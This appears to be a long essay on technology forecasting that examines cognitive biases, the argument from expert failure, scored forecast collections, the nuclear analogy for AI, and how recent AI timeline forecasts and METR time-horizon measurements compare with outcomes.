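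The experiments cannot measure this danger, because their correct answers assume that growth continues. Timmers and Wagenaar told participants to suppose that nothing would stop the trend. Outside the laboratory, trends often stop, and people may guess low partly because most of the growth they have seen levelled off. Exponential growth bias also does not explain why the atomic bomb surprised people, since earlier explosives showed no series of rapid doublings that anyone could misread.

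Timmers and Wagenaar also found that people guessed better when they saw the series inverted. A growing population, for example, becomes a falling number of square miles per person. They showed falling series to 35 students in Utrecht, and about a quarter extrapolated correctly. The typical value of β rose from 0.2 to between 0.5 and 0.7. Engineers already described engines this way, in pounds per horsepower. But a falling series can also mislead, because a straight line through Chanute's weights reaches zero in 1904.

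### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. It distorts the record people use to try to learn about forecasting.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. In one experiment, students read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Students who were not told how the war ended gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome about 38%, compared with about 21% among students who were told nothing. Being told a result also changed which facts in the account seemed relevant to the students. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked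 students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and most of the effect remained.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested how well people remember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. When the students later tried to recall their estimates for events they believed had happened, most remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

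The general effect has held up. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies in 2004 and found a modest average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Replications of individual studies have been less consistent. FORRT's replication catalogue, *Studies published in the 1970s*, lists two failures and one success for a 1975 study by Fischhoff.

Fischhoff's finding about relevance helps to explain why the first flight in 1903 looks inevitable. Modern readers know that the Wrights succeeded, so they notice the light engines, the gliders and Samuel Langley's flying model of 1896. They overlook Otto Lilienthal's death and the faulty lift tables, which were just as visible at the time. Similarly, Leo Szilard's 1933 idea of a chain reaction now seems prophetic, and people forget that he hoped to achieve it with beryllium or indium. Hindsight therefore makes the doubters seem to have ignored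 clear evidence, although much of it became clear only later.

Hindsight bias may explain why the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress in 1949 that the agency had misjudged the Soviet bomb by only a few months. But he also had an agency to defend, and his testimony can't show whether he misremembered the forecast or was trying to make it look better. Wilbur Wright's memory of his fifty-year forecast doesn't fit the pattern, because hindsight bias would have led him to remember being more hopeful.

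### When nobody knows a method

Hindsight bias makes past doubters look worse than they were, but some of them did reason badly. A common mistake is to treat the lack of a known method as proof that none exists.

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described two ways forecasters misjudge technology in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a "failure of nerve", a forecaster has all the relevant facts but won't accept the conclusion they point to. In a "failure of imagination", the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for important ones that nobody has discovered. Clarke used Newcomb as an example of failed nerve and Ernest Rutherford as an example of failed imagination.

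Neither Newcomb nor Rutherford fits Clarke's label very well. Newcomb lacked the Wrights' measurements, so he did not have all the facts. Rutherford had not ruled out an unknown method, as his remarks on neutrons showed. Clarke also chose the labels after the results were known, and he ran no experiment. But the distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A forecaster can guard against the first failure by doing the calculations, and against the second by reserving some probability for methods nobody has thought of.

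How much to reserve depends on how thorough the search has been. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that a method exists, and s the probability that the search would have found it by now if it does. After the search fails, the probability that a method exists is

p × (1 − s) / (1 − p × s)

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that an invention is possible. If inventors would have had a 95% chance of success had it been possible, their failure lowers that probability to about 5%. If they would have had only a 40% chance, it falls only to 37.5%. Until engines became light enough in the 1890s, inventors had almost no chance of building a powered machine that could carry a person, so centuries of failure were weak evidence about the 1900s. Newcomb thought those failures counted heavily against flight.

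People tend to neglect possibilities that nobody has listed for them. In 1978 Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave participants a chart of reasons why a car might fail to start, with a final category for all other problems. Participants with the full chart assigned about 8% of failures to that category. Others got a chart with several major causes missing and should have raised the category's share to about 47%, but they assigned it only about 14%. Experienced mechanics also overlooked much of what was missing. Later researchers have reproduced the effect but disagree about how much of it comes from forgetting causes and how much from the ambiguous wording of the categories. The problem is probably worse for technology forecasters, because mechanics are familiar with the faults in a car, whereas nobody could have listed fission in 1933.

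People also tend to reject claims that sound absurd, as the War Department did when it sent the Wrights its standard refusal. If only one letter in 500 from hopeful inventors described a machine that worked, an official who refused them all would be right 499 times. That policy is sensible unless the one working machine is worth more than the effort of checking all 500 claims. Henry Weaver needed only a day in Dayton to check the Wrights' claims.

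### Errors towards optimism

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when similar projects have usually run late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in the late 1970s. They argued that planners imagine the steps of the job in front of them and neglect how long similar jobs took.

Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked 37 Canadian students to predict how long they would need to finish their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took 55 days on average, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. In another experiment, students who connected their past experience with the task at hand were not too optimistic. Students were also not too optimistic about how long other people would take.

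Psychologists have since found the same optimism in plans for tax returns and Christmas shopping, though people often overestimate how long very short tasks will take. Cost estimates also tend to be too low. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues reported in 2002 that about nine in ten of 258 transport projects had cost more than their planners estimated, by 28% on average. They blamed deliberate understatement more than honest error, because low estimates make projects more likely to be approved.

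The American supersonic transport program spent a billion dollars without producing a prototype, and either explanation could account for this. Boeing's engineers may have underestimated the task, but they also had a reason to sound optimistic because they wanted to win the contract. The MAUD Committee's date for the bomb, which was about 18 months too early, is a clearer case of underestimation, though slow decisions in Washington caused part of that error.

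Vivid success stories also mislead because people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman called this habit the availability heuristic. In an experiment they published in 1973, participants listened to lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women, and others reversed the sexes. Afterwards, 80 of 99 participants wrongly thought that the sex with the more famous names was more numerous. Later experimenters have reproduced this effect.

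People tend to judge new technologies by the examples they remember, and the best-known inventions are the ones that succeeded. When Magruder quoted Newcomb's doubts about flight, he reminded his audience of an invention that had succeeded despite its critics. The cancelled nuclear-powered bomber would have been at least as relevant. Relying on memorable examples can also make forecasters too pessimistic, as when people judged the whole problem of flight by the crash of Langley's aircraft into the Potomac.

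Amara's law is the observation that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, who headed the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. But the idea was in circulation by 1965, when the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider quoted a similar "modern maxim" that compared one year with five or ten.

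People could overestimate change in the short run and underestimate it in the long run if they treat exponential growth as linear. A straight line drawn through a period of exponential growth can lie above the curve early on and below it later. In Lammers and colleagues' first study, the American participants' estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. But they were estimating past cases of a disease over only five days, so the study did not test long-run forecasts.

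No one seems to have tested the saying properly on technologies. Testing it would be hard because it doesn't specify how long the short run lasts, so its defenders can always say that a disappointing technology needs more time. The cases from aviation and nuclear energy fit it poorly. Newcomb and the New York Times underestimated the aeroplane in the short run, and the predictions of cheap electricity by Lewis Strauss and fusion power by Homi Bhabha remain unfulfilled after seventy years.

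### Which way the errors point

| Habit | Usual effect on forecasts | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth bias | Too slow | A low guess may be closer if growth is about to level off |
| Hindsight bias | No fixed direction | Contempt for past doubters may make the next forecast too fast |
| Treating an unknown method as impossible | Too slow | None, though the doubter is often right |
| Planning fallacy | Too fast | Outsiders don't share the planner's optimism |
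| Vivid success stories | Too fast | Vivid failures make forecasts too slow |
| Amara's law, if true | Too fast at first, then too slow | Fusion has disappointed in both the short and the long run |

All of this is indirect evidence about experts. Timmers and Wagenaar gave their students 30 seconds for each problem and told them not to use formal mathematics. The committees of 1941 had weeks, and used logarithms to work out how many stages a separation plant would need. People who forecast AI from measured trends commonly plot them on logarithmic charts, which make exponential growth much easier to read but can't show whether it will last. Expertise protects people only partly, as the mathematically trained participants and the mechanics showed. But experts' worst errors about technology came mostly from not knowing facts, such as the purity of Soviet calcium or the existence of fission,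 whereas psychologists' experiments usually supply all the facts.

It is also too easy to find a bias that fits an error after the event. Exponential growth bias can explain a predicted date that was too late, and the planning fallacy can explain one that was too early, so together they could explain almost any missed date. A fair test would be to use these biases to predict, before the outcome is known, which forecasters will be wrong and in which direction. The planning fallacy comes closest to passing, because it predicts that people will underestimate how long their own work will take. But Wilbur Wright's fifty-year forecast was about his own work, and it was far too pessimistic.

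## What a list of failed predictions can prove

Experiments on students are only indirect evidence about experts, so writers who warn against dismissing AGI usually cite experts who were wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the dangers of advanced AI, did this in a 2017 essay. The computer scientist Stuart Russell did it in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord did it in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. They drew on the same few cases: Ernest Rutherford on atomic power, Enrico Fermi on the chain reaction and Wilbur Wright on flight. In *Failures in technology forecasting*, Michael Aird asks how much such a list can show.

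### The argument from expert failure

Pieced together from its different versions, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Rutherford, Fermi and Wright knew as much about their subjects as anyone alive.
2. Each called his technology remote or hopeless less than ten years before it worked. Wright was only two years from success.
3. None of them was especially careless. A technology seems far off to anyone who can't yet see how to build it, and it seems just as far off two years before it arrives as fifty years before.
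4. AI researchers who think AGI is remote can't see how to build it either, and those outside the leading project know less than the people inside it.
5. Their confidence is therefore weak evidence that AGI is far off.

Ord makes the modest claim that a confident denial from eminent scientists is a reason to doubt a technology, "but not to bet our lives against it". Yudkowsky adds that there will be no "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning no sign that everyone accepts before AGI exists, and that people waiting for one should therefore start work on safety now.

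Neither of them infers from these cases that AGI is near, and a short calculation shows why nobody should. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and then hears experts say it is further off than that. Let a be the probability that experts would say so if AGI were in fact near, and b the probability that they would say so if it were far off. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster's new probability is

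0.2a / (0.2a + 0.8b)

If a is 60% and b is 90%, the experts' denial lowers the probability from 20% to 14%. If a and b are equal, the probability stays at 20%. The claim that a technology seems equally remote when it is two years away and when it is fifty years away means that a and b are equal. So even if this claim is right, the forecaster needs other evidence to go above 20%.

An expert's denial would raise the probability that a technology was near only if experts made such denials more often when it was near. A commenter on Aird's essay raised this possibility, because Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy had spurred Leo Szilard to prove him wrong. Aird expected any such effect to be hidden by random errors and a weak tendency for experts to be right.

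The famous cases can't show that a and b are equal, either, because in all of them experts doubted a technology that was near. A fair comparison would also count the technologies that experts rightly called remote and those they saw coming, such as the atomic bomb, which the American committees of 1941 foresaw.

### How the cases reached the list

Aird replied in part that the cases are unclear. For example, Fermi's "remote possibility" meant ten percent, and Wright's estimate of fifty years comes from a speech he gave long afterwards. One reader answered that these flaws are probably no worse than those of the average twentieth-century prediction, and that anyone can find an excuse for a failed forecast. Aird partly agreed, but thought that how the cases came to be on the list might matter more.

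Aird guesses that Ord and Yudkowsky either went looking for failures or already knew of many forecasts and mentioned the ones that suited their point. Either would be a selection effect, a distortion caused by choosing examples that fit the conclusion. Aird illustrates it with two extreme hypotheses, that experts' technology forecasts are right 99% of the time or only 1% of the time. He thinks a person looking for four clear failures would be almost as likely to find them under the first hypothesis as under the second.

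The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

If experts are wrong 99% of the time, the probability that four randomly chosen forecasts all turn out wrong is 0.99⁴. If they are wrong 1% of the time, it is 0.01⁴. The first probability is about 96 million times the second, so four random cases would be enough to decide between the two rates. Another of Aird's readers made a similar point about small samples, noting that someone with no idea what a jelly baby weighs learns a great deal from weighing one. This works only if the jelly baby is picked at random from the packet.

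Now suppose that people search through N forecasts and report any failures they find. If each forecast has a probability q of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability that the pool contains at least four failures is

1 − Σ C(N, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)^(N − i), summed over i = 0, 1, 2, 3

where C(N, i) is the number of ways of choosing i forecasts from N. If experts are wrong 99% of the time, this is practically 1 for any pool in the table.

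| Forecasts searched | Chance of at least four failures if experts are wrong 1% of the time | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 54 |
| 300 | 35% | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 1.00 |

If someone thought the two hypotheses equally likely, finding four failures among 1,000 forecasts should raise their confidence that experts are nearly always wrong from 50% to 50.3%. This calculation assumes that the searchers find every failure. If they miss some, they need a larger pool to be equally sure of finding four. But experts have made many thousands of predictions about technology, so Aird's point holds for forecasts in general.

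The list shows that an expert's denial guarantees nothing, since one failed prediction is enough to show this. Aird says readers should change their minds a good deal only if they started out thinking experts were almost certainly right, and he suspects that many people do start out thinking this.

He also speculates that clear cases may be hard to find, since several authors keep using the same murky ones, though he had not searched for any. Simon Newcomb's published case against the aeroplane and General Groves's forecast to the Senate about the Soviet bomb are both clear. They are better examples than Wright's remark, but people remember all three because they were wrong, so adding these two to the list hardly changes the likelihood ratio.

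### When a rare failure is enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also replied to Aird, argued that even hand-picked cases can be informative if the set they come from is small. If history contains only about 100 important technological advances, and aircraft and nuclear weapons both surprised almost the whole world, then the chance that the next important advance will do the same is at least 2%. Aird called this a good point that he had not considered.

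The 2% figure is uncertain. Kokotajlo admitted that he had no principled way of listing the hundred advances, and even if they were a random sample, two surprises in a hundred would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The list would also include only technologies that arrived, so it would leave out fusion power stations and nuclear-powered bombers. The figure therefore estimates how often the important technologies that do arrive come as a surprise. That supports Yudkowsky's claim that AGI might arrive without an agreed warning, but it can't show how likely a doubted technology is to arrive at all.

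Still, a small chance may be enough to justify preparing. Let p be the probability that AGI arrives soon despite the experts' doubts, L the loss if nobody has prepared, f the share of that loss that preparation would prevent, and C the cost of preparing. Preparation is worth its cost on average if

p × f × L > C

With p at 2% and f at 10%, the loss has to be more than 500 times the cost. A disaster that could kill everyone easily meets that condition, which is why Ord can accept that experts are usually right and still refuse to rely on them. Isidor Rabi made the same point in his reply to Fermi.

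This is the best use of the famous failures, because it needs only a few of them. But the result now depends mostly on f and L, and the history of flight and fission gives no evidence about either. The same inequality would justify spending on any disaster that someone describes as large enough. A government may hear of a hundred such dangers, as the War Department heard of many flying machines. Expert error is a reason to look at the evidence about each one, but the government still needs that evidence to decide which to take seriously.

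### Scored collections of forecasts

A forecaster who wants an error rate has to score a whole collection, successes included. Several people have tried.

The most famous collection comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. They listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from "a truly remarkable prediction" down to "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least the second-highest grade, and about 45% met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation for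 months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates, though they may only have meant that they thought the innovations fairly likely. They called a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", which allows odds of up to five to one in favour, or a probability of 83%. So they must have thought the main hundred likelier than that. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

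Albright (2002) found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. He attributes the higher accuracy to steady trends of rising capability and falling cost, which were already visible in 1967.

Dan Luu, a programmer, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and checked those of their predictions that were specific and old enough to judge. Ray Kurzweil, who expects computing power and much else to keep growing exponentially, has claimed that 86% of one list of his predictions were correct, but Luu put the figure at 7%. In 2001 Kurzweil wrongly predicted that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on roughly the first half of a 1997 book, and Patrick Dixon, a writer on business trends, scored 10%. No other futurist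 on the list did better on predictions precise enough to score.

For comparison, Luu looked at people he remembered as good predictors. The software engineer Steve Yegge got four and a half out of nine predictions right, and the economist Bryan Caplan, by his own count, won all 23 of his bets. But Luu picked them knowing that they had done well, which is the same selection effect in reverse. Caplan also wins mostly by betting against other people's rash claims, so his record is little guide to predicting a large change. Luu thinks the better forecasters had detailed knowledge of their subject and studied their own mistakes. That fits the committees of 1941, though Luu did his own grading of the futurists and Yegge.

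Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reached a more favorable conclusion. He wanted people who had thought about the future but were not famous for being right, so he chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The firm Arb Research collected 475 files of their non-fiction, about a third of the total, and scored the predictions in them. On forecasts at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time, and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, whose predictions were detailed and not obvious, but not by Heinlein, some of whose correct predictions were safe ones, such as that nobody would travel in time.

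Grading predictions is a problem in all such work. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb's graders marked this incorrect, though a man orbited the Earth twelve years later. A reader of Karnofsky's post complained about the grade.

Military planners need forecasts decades ahead because major weapons can take 20 years to develop. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collects 81 forecasts for 2020, published between 1991 and 2000 by five authors or groups, one of them a novelist. The forecasts included laser-guided tank shells, robotic scouts and swarms of armed drones. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world. They counted a technology as existing if someone had built and tested a complete system, sold one,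 or used one, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti rate the overall accuracy as "quite high".

That test was lenient. It required only a working demonstration, which can come many years before large-scale use. The researchers also removed vague forecasts before scoring and gave partial credit for near misses. In a stricter 2013 study, which Kott and Perconti summarise, Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A ten-year forecast, for example, succeeded if the event came 7 to 13 years after the forecast was made. By this rule, 38 to 39% of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of the longer ones did.

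*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same 30% rule to forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. They covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Mullins's team found 761 forecasts that were specific enough to check, established the outcomes of 435, and analysed 423. The forecasts did better than uninformed guesses, and those based on trends did better than those based on expert opinion. Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found no difference in accuracy between shorter and longer forecast periods.

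### Early and late errors

| Forecasts | Share correct | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, 100 innovations by 2000 | About 45% | All 55 or so misses ran early |
| Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon, scored by Luu | 3 to 10% | Mostly early |
| Kott and Perconti, 81 military technologies by 2020 | "Quite high" | Any miss ran early |
| Mullins, 423 forecasts on many subjects | Better than uninformed guesses | Early and late equally often |

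A forecast runs early if it predicts an event sooner than the event happens. Most of these collections could hardly have contained any other kind of error, because they count a prediction that a technology will exist by 2000 as a success whether the technology arrives in 1999 or 1970. Such a prediction can only be wrong by being too early.

Mullins could detect both forecasts that predicted events too early and forecasts that predicted them too late, and found the two equally common. But she measured timing errors by comparing the predicted date with the actual one, which leaves out the most premature forecasts, those of events that have never happened. Forecasts that are too early may therefore be more common than her result suggests.

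The argument from expert failure depends on how often experts are wrong when they say that a technology is impossible or remote, and none of these studies gives that rate. Nearly all the forecasts are predictions that something will happen. Kott and Perconti also summarise one exception, a set of 18 forecasts about mental health care from 1981. Half of them predicted that something would occur by 2011, and half that something would not. Thirteen were right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in twenty. But eighteen forecasts in one branch of medicine are too few to establish anything about physicists or AI researchers.

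Any error rate for denials would also depend on which denials were counted. Including Heinlein's rejection of time travel would improve the experts' record, as would including every rejection of a perpetual-motion machine. Kokotajlo suggested a better starting point, the sudden technological jumps that AI Impacts had collected. Researchers chose these jumps by how far they departed from a trend, so someone could ask how many had surprised experts at the time.

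Luke Muehlhauser looked for better evidence, but he writes in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that the existing studies share many limitations and that even the one he commissioned from Mullins was difficult to learn from. The collections of scored forecasts still correct the impression, left by Rutherford and Wright, that experts expect too little from technology. Confident people have often expected too much, and a list of their failures would be just as easy to compile.

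### The atomic bomb as a guide to AI

The examples of Rutherford and Fermi are especially important to this argument because many writers treat nuclear weapons as the closest precedent for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some propose an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, suggesting that rival states could deter one another from seizing a lead in AI by threatening to sabotage the necessary computer systems.

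Critics object that AI and nuclear technology are too different for such borrowing. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful even where they differ, because it supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It also shows what may fail. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. This is a good defence of the analogy for policymakers, but it doesn't help forecasters, who can use the bomb's timeline to predict AI's only if AI resembles the bomb in the factors that determined how fast the bomb was developed.

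Nuclear technology and AI differ in one such respect, their funding. Governments controlled nuclear technology from early on, while private companies lead AI development. The Manhattan Project could spend at least 15 times what its advisers had expected without selling anything. AI companies need investors and customers, who may lose interest, as the airlines did with supersonic transport. But a company with customers also has to release products along the way, which outsiders can test.

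Yudkowsky thinks there is a significant chance that outsiders will see little sign of AGI before it exists, as they saw little sign of the bomb before Hiroshima. Others disagree. Aird replied in 2020 that the bomb was a secret military project, whereas AI research was, if anything, worryingly open. Kokotajlo pointed out that OpenAI, one of the leading companies, had recently begun to publish less, and argued that what matters is how open the research is when the decisive advances come. Hatz describes a study of the Manhattan Project by Ord, who expects the key ideas to leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos. But leaks can reach rivals before they reach the public, as when Soviet leaders learned of the American bomb project before American newspaper readers did.

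The bomb also had a sharp physical threshold, the critical mass, which physicists could calculate roughly once they had measured how neutrons behave in uranium. AI has no known equivalent, so nobody can calculate how far away AGI is, and people disagree about where it begins. A complete surprise is less likely with AI, though, because weaker systems come first and can be useful long before anyone would call them AGI. If AI systems came to do most of the work of improving AI, progress might speed up further progress, somewhat as in a chain reaction, but forecasters have no measured constant, like the number of neutrons per fission, from which to calculate when that would happen.

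An AI model is much easier to copy than the bomb was. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets designs, but they still had to find uranium and build reactors, and they took four years. A trained AI model is a file, and Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, note that publishing one has no direct nuclear parallel, since anyone with enough computers could then run it. The time between the first AGI and the second could therefore be far shorter than the Soviet delay.

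Even a close historical parallel would give forecasters only one case. Hatz reports that several of the scholars she reviewed worry about this, and Ord adds that nobody can rerun history to see other outcomes. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission nine months before Germany invaded Poland. If they had discovered it in 1928, or if there had been no war, the same physics might have led to a bomb after twenty years instead of six and a half.

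## How forecasts of AI have fared

The most famous failed forecasts of AI expected progress too soon. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many of them to their original sources, puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, within a factor of 1½, or between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years.

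Some of the quotations are unreliable. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains obvious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". A 1972 survey is a better guide to what the field believed. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. The last group was the largest and was right, while nearly six in ten respondents expected such computers too early.

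### Two surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Scott Alexander later graded the forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six were late. The researchers had expected AI to write a good school history essay in 2023, and by his grading it did.

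Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same questions and mostly different researchers. This time AI reached nine milestones earlier than the median forecast and none later. For eight of the nine, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of it happening so early. ChatGPT met five of the milestones three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. The researchers also gave future dates for things that AI had already done. For example, they expected a program to beat top poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019.

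Alexander suspects that many of the surveyed researchers named an interval that sounded reasonable, whatever the year. In the six years between the surveys, the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years. They would have moved by six years if every researcher had repeated the same interval, and would not have moved if every researcher had kept to a fixed date. The people who kept predicting a Soviet bomb in five years also repeated the same interval. If Alexander is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because the intervals that sounded reasonable happened to be about right.

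The wording of the questions also mattered. Grace asked researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked the same about every occupation, the median was 2138. Few of the researchers can have thought either question through.

Experienced forecasters have done better, though AI seems hard for them too. On Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions, forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, and by 0.88 points on the 56 questions about AI. Alexander points out that the AI questions may have been harder.

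### Recent forecasts against outcomes

Forecasts of scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, are easier to grade. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, asked what the best score would be on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming-contest questions. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, more than twice the forecast, on one set of these problems, though another set might be harder.

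The institute's 2026 panel also expected that, by the end of the year, the best model could complete 80% of tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. By May, the measured figure had reached 3.1 hours. If it doubles every four months, it would take about 16 more days to reach 3.4 hours.

People who expected very rapid change, by contrast, have mostly overestimated its pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had defended hand-picked cases in his reply to Michael Aird, went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and far surpasses people during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised this to about 75% using newer data. At 65%, a year of predicted progress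 takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16.

*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached only 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated progress on the test, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the result was 81%. But they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. *AI 2027* was closer on revenue, predicting $18 billion a year for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion.

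One of the grades depends on whether the forecast is taken to be the group's published graph or the model behind it. The length of programming task that AI could complete grew at 66% of the pace on the graph, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace on the model's central path. The forecasters graded themselves, though they published a spreadsheet of every prediction for others to check. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised their overall mark from 65% to 75%, but they chose the lower figure.

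Metaculus users have also pushed a date back, moving their median for "weakly general AI" from 2027 to 2028 between August 2025 and July 2026. The receding date looks like the habit Alexander described. It may also reflect an awkward question. To meet its criteria, a single system must do well in a school-leaving exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games, pass for human in conversation and explain its choices to judges. A company could have models that can do most of this but have no reason to enter one for the whole test.

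### METR's time horizons

Many of these forecasts use a measure from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and gave the same tasks to the models. They then fitted a curve relating each model's success to the human time. It has the form

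P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is its 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, and 95% of the time on tasks a nineteenth as long. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have a 95% horizon of 50 minutes.

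The best model in the first study was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) gives the model's horizon as 59 minutes and reports that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though faster in 2024. Forecasters had to choose between the long-term doubling time of 207 days and a recent one closer to four months, which lead to very different forecasts within two years.

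| Starting from 59 minutes in February 2025 | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings in two years | 3.5 | 6 |
| Growth in two years | 11.5 times | 64 times |
| Horizon in February 2027 | 11 hours | 63 hours |
| Horizon reaches a month of work (167 hours) | May 2029 | August 2027 |

METR's own extrapolation in 2025 put the last of these dates between late 2028 and early 2031.

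The faster rate has been more accurate so far. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. One of these models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, came out 18 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its horizon would be about 6 hours if horizons had doubled every 207 days, and about 22 hours if they had doubled every four months. METR has changed its tasks since 2025, so the comparison is rough, but a working week is well beyond the slower forecast.

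The trend has also continued despite at least one prediction that it would slow. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, because much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and companies could not keep raising its share of their computing budgets indefinitely. Doubling every 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase each year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November, though it could still come in 2027.

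### How far to trust the measurements

METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable when they are measured on its earlier set of tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks in the original calculation took people 8 hours or less. When a model completes nearly all of them, a handful of long tasks determines where the fitted curve falls to 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR gave a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and called the estimate "extremely noisy". At a doubling time of four months, the two ends of that range are about 15 months apart.

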